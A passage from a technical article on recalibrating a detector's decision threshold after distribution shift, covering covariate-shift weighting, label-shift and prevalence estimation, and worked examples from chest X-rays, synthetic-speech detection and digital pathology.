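1. Train a classifier to tell source traffic from target traffic. No labels for harm are necessary.
2. Use its output to estimate w(x) = q(x)/p(x), where p(x) and q(x) measure how common input x is in source and target traffic.
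3. Give each stored benign item the weight w(x).
4. Set T so that the items above it carry a share α of the total weight.

The method relies on what Tasche and others call covariate shift, which means that the inputs change but the probability that a given input is positive does not. Under that assumption, the distribution of benign items on the target is

q(x | benign) = q(x)·P(benign | x) / Q(benign),

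where Q(benign) is the benign share of target traffic. The same formula holds on the source, with p in place of q and the source's benign share in place of Q(benign). Dividing one by the other cancels P(benign | x) and leaves w(x) times a constant, so weights learned from mixed traffic are also correct for the benign items within it.

This derivation compares all source traffic with all target traffic. An operator who instead compares the benign calibration set with target traffic will give too much weight to benign items that look harmful, because the traffic contains harmful items and the calibration set doesn't. Those benign items tend to have high scores, so T will be too high.

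Suppose that 1,000 stored benign prompts include 900 ordinary questions, four of which score above T, and 100 requests about code, six of which do. The FPR is 1%. If half of the new benign traffic is about code, each question gets a weight of 5/9 and each request about code a weight of 5. The estimated FPR rises to 3.2%, which is correct if the scores within each group haven't changed. To bring it back to 1%, the operator has to raise T until the prompts above it have a total weight of at most 10, which is the weight of two requests about code. The new threshold therefore depends on very few prompts, and by a standard formula the weighted set provides only as much information as about 360 unweighted prompts.

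Weighting also requires overlap between the old and new inputs. If users start writing in a language that is missing from the stored prompts, no weighting of those prompts can represent the new inputs.

A study of chest X-rays suggests how both assumptions can fail. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish the training images in a widely used children's pneumonia collection from its official test images. Its AUROC was 0.697 overall but 0.898 on images of healthy children, the benign items here. When the two sets are that easy to separate, a few training images would probably receive most of the weight.

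They also predicted pneumonia from file properties alone, such as image dimensions and file size. The average of the TPR and specificity was 0.992 within the training images and 0.496, no better than guessing, on the test images. The relation between those properties and the diagnosis did not hold in the test images, so a detector that relied on them would violate the covariate-shift assumption.

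### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Label-shift correction makes the opposite assumption, that the prevalence has changed but the distribution within each class has not. The old T then still gives its target false-positive rate, so only the probabilities need adjusting. Bayes' rule gives the adjustment, as described earlier, and Tasche traces it to Saerens and colleagues (2002). Sun, Song and Hero note in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* that it requires well-calibrated probabilities and knowledge of the new prevalence.

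That prevalence can come from unlabelled traffic. In a method associated with Lipton and colleagues (2018), the operator assumes that the TPR and FPR measured on the source still hold, and solves the equation for the flagged share:

π = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example at the start of this section, an FPR of 1%, a TPR of 81% and a flagged share of 5% give an estimated prevalence of 5%. This estimate is correct if 500 of the 10,000 items are positive. If all 10,000 are benign and the FPR has risen to 5%, the estimate is still 5%, and the operator will mistake 400 extra false alarms for attacks. Comparing the traffic's full score histogram with a mixture of the source's benign and positive histograms can sometimes rule out label shift, but not here, because the two cases can have identical histograms.

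Another use of a known prevalence is to flag exactly that share of traffic, which Vangala and colleagues include as a sensitivity analysis. The number of false alarms then equals the number of misses, so

FPR = π(1 − TPR)/(1 − π).

The rule sets the threshold so that false positives and false negatives are equal in number, regardless of any target FPR. In the test images, where 62.5% of children have pneumonia, a TPR of 93% would come with an FPR of 11.7%. In traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, the FPR could not exceed about 0.1%, even if the operator would accept 1%.

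Adjusting scores to match the prevalence can cause harm even when the prevalence comes from labelled data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, studied a system that clears some lung-cancer patients without human review. They added a constant to the log-odds of every predicted risk until the average matched the prevalence in a labelled pilot group, then set one threshold on a separate group of labelled patients. The corrected system sent fewer patients to review, but some of those it cleared went on to have the event it was meant to predict. About 23% of patients had the event, so the threshold mostly reflected patients who did not. A guarantee of 90% coverage across all patients can hold even if only 56% of those who have the event are covered.

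### Seven corrections to a speech detector

The broadest test of threshold corrections based on unlabelled traffic is in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026). They applied a synthetic-speech detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, a standard collection of genuine and fake recordings, to two other collections. Earlier detectors had also done badly on the first, In-the-Wild, and the second, ASVspoof 2021 DF, includes compressed audio. The detector gives higher scores to genuine speech, but the rates below treat fake speech as positive, so a false alarm is a genuine recording that the detector rejects.

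Zhou and Wang measured ranking by the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the FPR equals the share of positive items missed. The EER rose from 0.21% on the source to 11.2% on In-the-Wild and 7.9% on ASVspoof 2021 DF, so the ranking got worse as well. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, these figures would correspond to AUROCs of nearly 1 on the source, 0.957 on In-the-Wild and 0.977 on ASVspoof 2021 DF.

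The misplaced threshold caused far more false rejections on In-the-Wild than the loss of ranking did. Zhou and Wang had set it at the point where both error rates on the source data were 0.21%. On In-the-Wild, it rejected 78.7% of genuine speech. A better threshold would have rejected 11.2% and missed the same share of fakes. The next table shows the effect of each correction. For every correction except the pseudo-label method, they also applied the correction to the source data and reset the threshold there. Their results table covers only three of the seven corrections for ASVspoof 2021 DF.

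| Correction | FPR, In-the-Wild | TPR, In-the-Wild | FPR, 2021 DF | TPR, 2021 DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 99.7% | 33.9% | 99.8% |
| Standardize the scores | 89.9% | 99.9% | – | – |
| Match the average embedding | 93.2% | 99.9% | – | – |
| Match the embeddings' averages and correlations | 87.2% | 99.8% | 30.5% | 99.5% |
| Fit to pseudo-labels | 47.3% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Compare with similar target recordings | 77.5% | 56.1% | – | – |
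| Compare with genuine source recordings | 76.1% | 98.8% | 35.8% | 99.6% |
| Recompute the network's internal averages | 78.3% | 99.7% | – | – |

Standardizing the scores and matching the average embedding made the FPR worse for much the same reason that restandardization did in Shire and Kim's test. About 90% of the source recordings were fake, compared with 37% of In-the-Wild, so In-the-Wild should look less fake on average. Forcing the averages to match made its genuine speech look more fake.

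The pseudo-label method had the best result on In-the-Wild and the worst on ASVspoof 2021 DF. It treats the quarter of recordings with the most suspicious scores as fake and the quarter with the least suspicious as genuine, then fits a boundary between them. On In-the-Wild, where 63% of recordings are genuine, the true boundary between the classes lies between these quarters. On ASVspoof 2021 DF, where 96% are fake, both quarters consist almost entirely of fakes. The fitted boundary separated some fakes from others, and the detector accepted every recording.

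The fit also has no unique answer, because many boundaries separate the two quarters perfectly. When Zhou and Wang ran the same fit to convergence, the average of the two error rates on ASVspoof 2021 DF fell from 50% to 17.4%, still no better than the 17.1% without correction.

The reverse of this failure seems likely for a detector of rare attacks. Nearly all the items in both quarters would be benign, and any boundary between the quarters would flag at least 25% of traffic. Even in the successful case, the FPR was 47.3%.

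Comparing each recording with the 100 most similar ones in the target collection damaged the ranking, raising the EER to 60%. A fake recording's nearest neighbours are mostly other fakes, so the comparison removes the difference the detector is supposed to measure. None of the seven corrections lowered the EER by more than 1% of its value, and none of those reported for both collections reduced the average error on both. The experiments used only one detector and a subset of ASVspoof 2021 DF, so the sizes of these effects may differ with other detectors or data.

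### Matching tile scores in pathology

Pignet, Klein and colleagues (2025) describe a more successful method in *Robust sensitivity control in digital pathology via tile score distribution matching*. They studied models that read scanned tissue slides, including one that detects microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some tumours. They had set its threshold for a TPR of 90%, not for a target FPR. On a cohort of 602 patients from elsewhere, the same threshold gave a TPR of 32% (20% in another passage of the paper), and the AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.898. Restoring the 90% TPR on the new cohort would have required lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.15.

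These models cut a slide into many small tiles, score each tile, and compute the slide's score from the highest and lowest tile scores. Tile-score matching adjusts the tiles:

1. Collect a few slides from the new hospital, and find out what share of them are positive.
2. Mix the training set's positive and negative tile scores in that proportion, to get the distribution that the new tiles should have.
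3. Replace each new tile score with the one that has the same rank in this reference distribution, M(x) = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(x)).
4. Compute the slide's score from the adjusted tiles, and apply the old threshold.

With 30 slides, this brought the TPR back to about 90% across nine combinations of task and cohort, according to charts from Pignet and colleagues that give no exact figures. The AUROC on the 602 patients barely changed, at 0.903. An earlier method that matches whole-slide scores fell short with so few slides, because it had only 30 scores to match, even though the slides contain a very large number of tiles.

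The mixing in step 2 matters because prevalence was 18% in the training data and 26% in the new cohort. If nothing else differed, and scores followed the Gaussian example with a threshold that gives a TPR of 90%, matching whole score distributions without adjusting for prevalence would cut the TPR to about 73%.

The operator therefore needs labelled training data and the prevalence among the calibration slides. Finding the prevalence usually requires diagnosing those slides, and the operator can then use the diagnoses to set the threshold directly. Pignet and colleagues tried this with positive slides only, and the average TPR was similar to that from matching, though it varied more between samples. Matching had a clearer advantage when there were only five positive slides, because it could also use up to 20 negative ones.

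Their proof that the TPR carries over applies only when every calibration slide is positive, and it assumes that tiles from slides with the same diagnosis are independent. They say the method extends to a chosen specificity by using negative slides instead, but that requires known benign items, which this operator was trying to do without.

### When can traffic stand in for benign items?

The best case for unlabelled traffic is a service where positive items are known to be very rare. The operator can then treat all traffic as benign and set T so that a share α of it lies above. The resulting FPR is lower than α if the detector works at all, because positive items take up some of the places above T. It always lies between

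(α − π)/(1 − π) and α/(1 − π).

The lower limit applies if the detector catches every positive item, and the upper limit if it catches none. The table shows the results for the Gaussian example with α at 1%.

| Prevalence in traffic | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.93% | 74% |
| 1% | 0.38% | 63% |
| 5% | 0.006% | 20% |

As a rule of thumb, the FPR will be within about 10% of its target if the prevalence is at most a tenth of that target. That means a prevalence of at most 0.1% for a 1% target, and at most 0.01% for a 0.1% target.

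When that condition holds, unlabelled traffic can set the threshold more accurately than a small labelled set. With 100 known benign items and a target average FPR of 1%, the threshold is the highest of their scores, and the realised FPR will lie between 0.03% and 3.6% in 95% of cases. With 100,000 independent items of traffic and a prevalence between zero and 0.1%, the corresponding range is about 0.84% to 1.06%. An organisation whose privacy rules prevent staff from reading ordinary messages might reasonably choose to use unlabelled traffic.

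But the operator has to get the prevalence limit from a source other than the scores, such as past audits, and the limit has to stay valid. Attackers decide how many attacks to send, so a limit based on last month's traffic may not hold during a campaign. Items crafted to score high are a particular risk because each one raises T.

Labelling a small random sample of the items above T can remove much of this uncertainty. In the example of 10,000 items, a reviewer could label a random 100 of the 500 items above T. If 81 of them are positive, roughly 95 of the 500 flags are false alarms, and the FPR is about 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.5%. If none of the 100 are positive, the FPR is close to 5%. The reviewer doesn't need to examine the 9,500 items below T, because missed positives change the estimate only slightly if they are a small part of the traffic.
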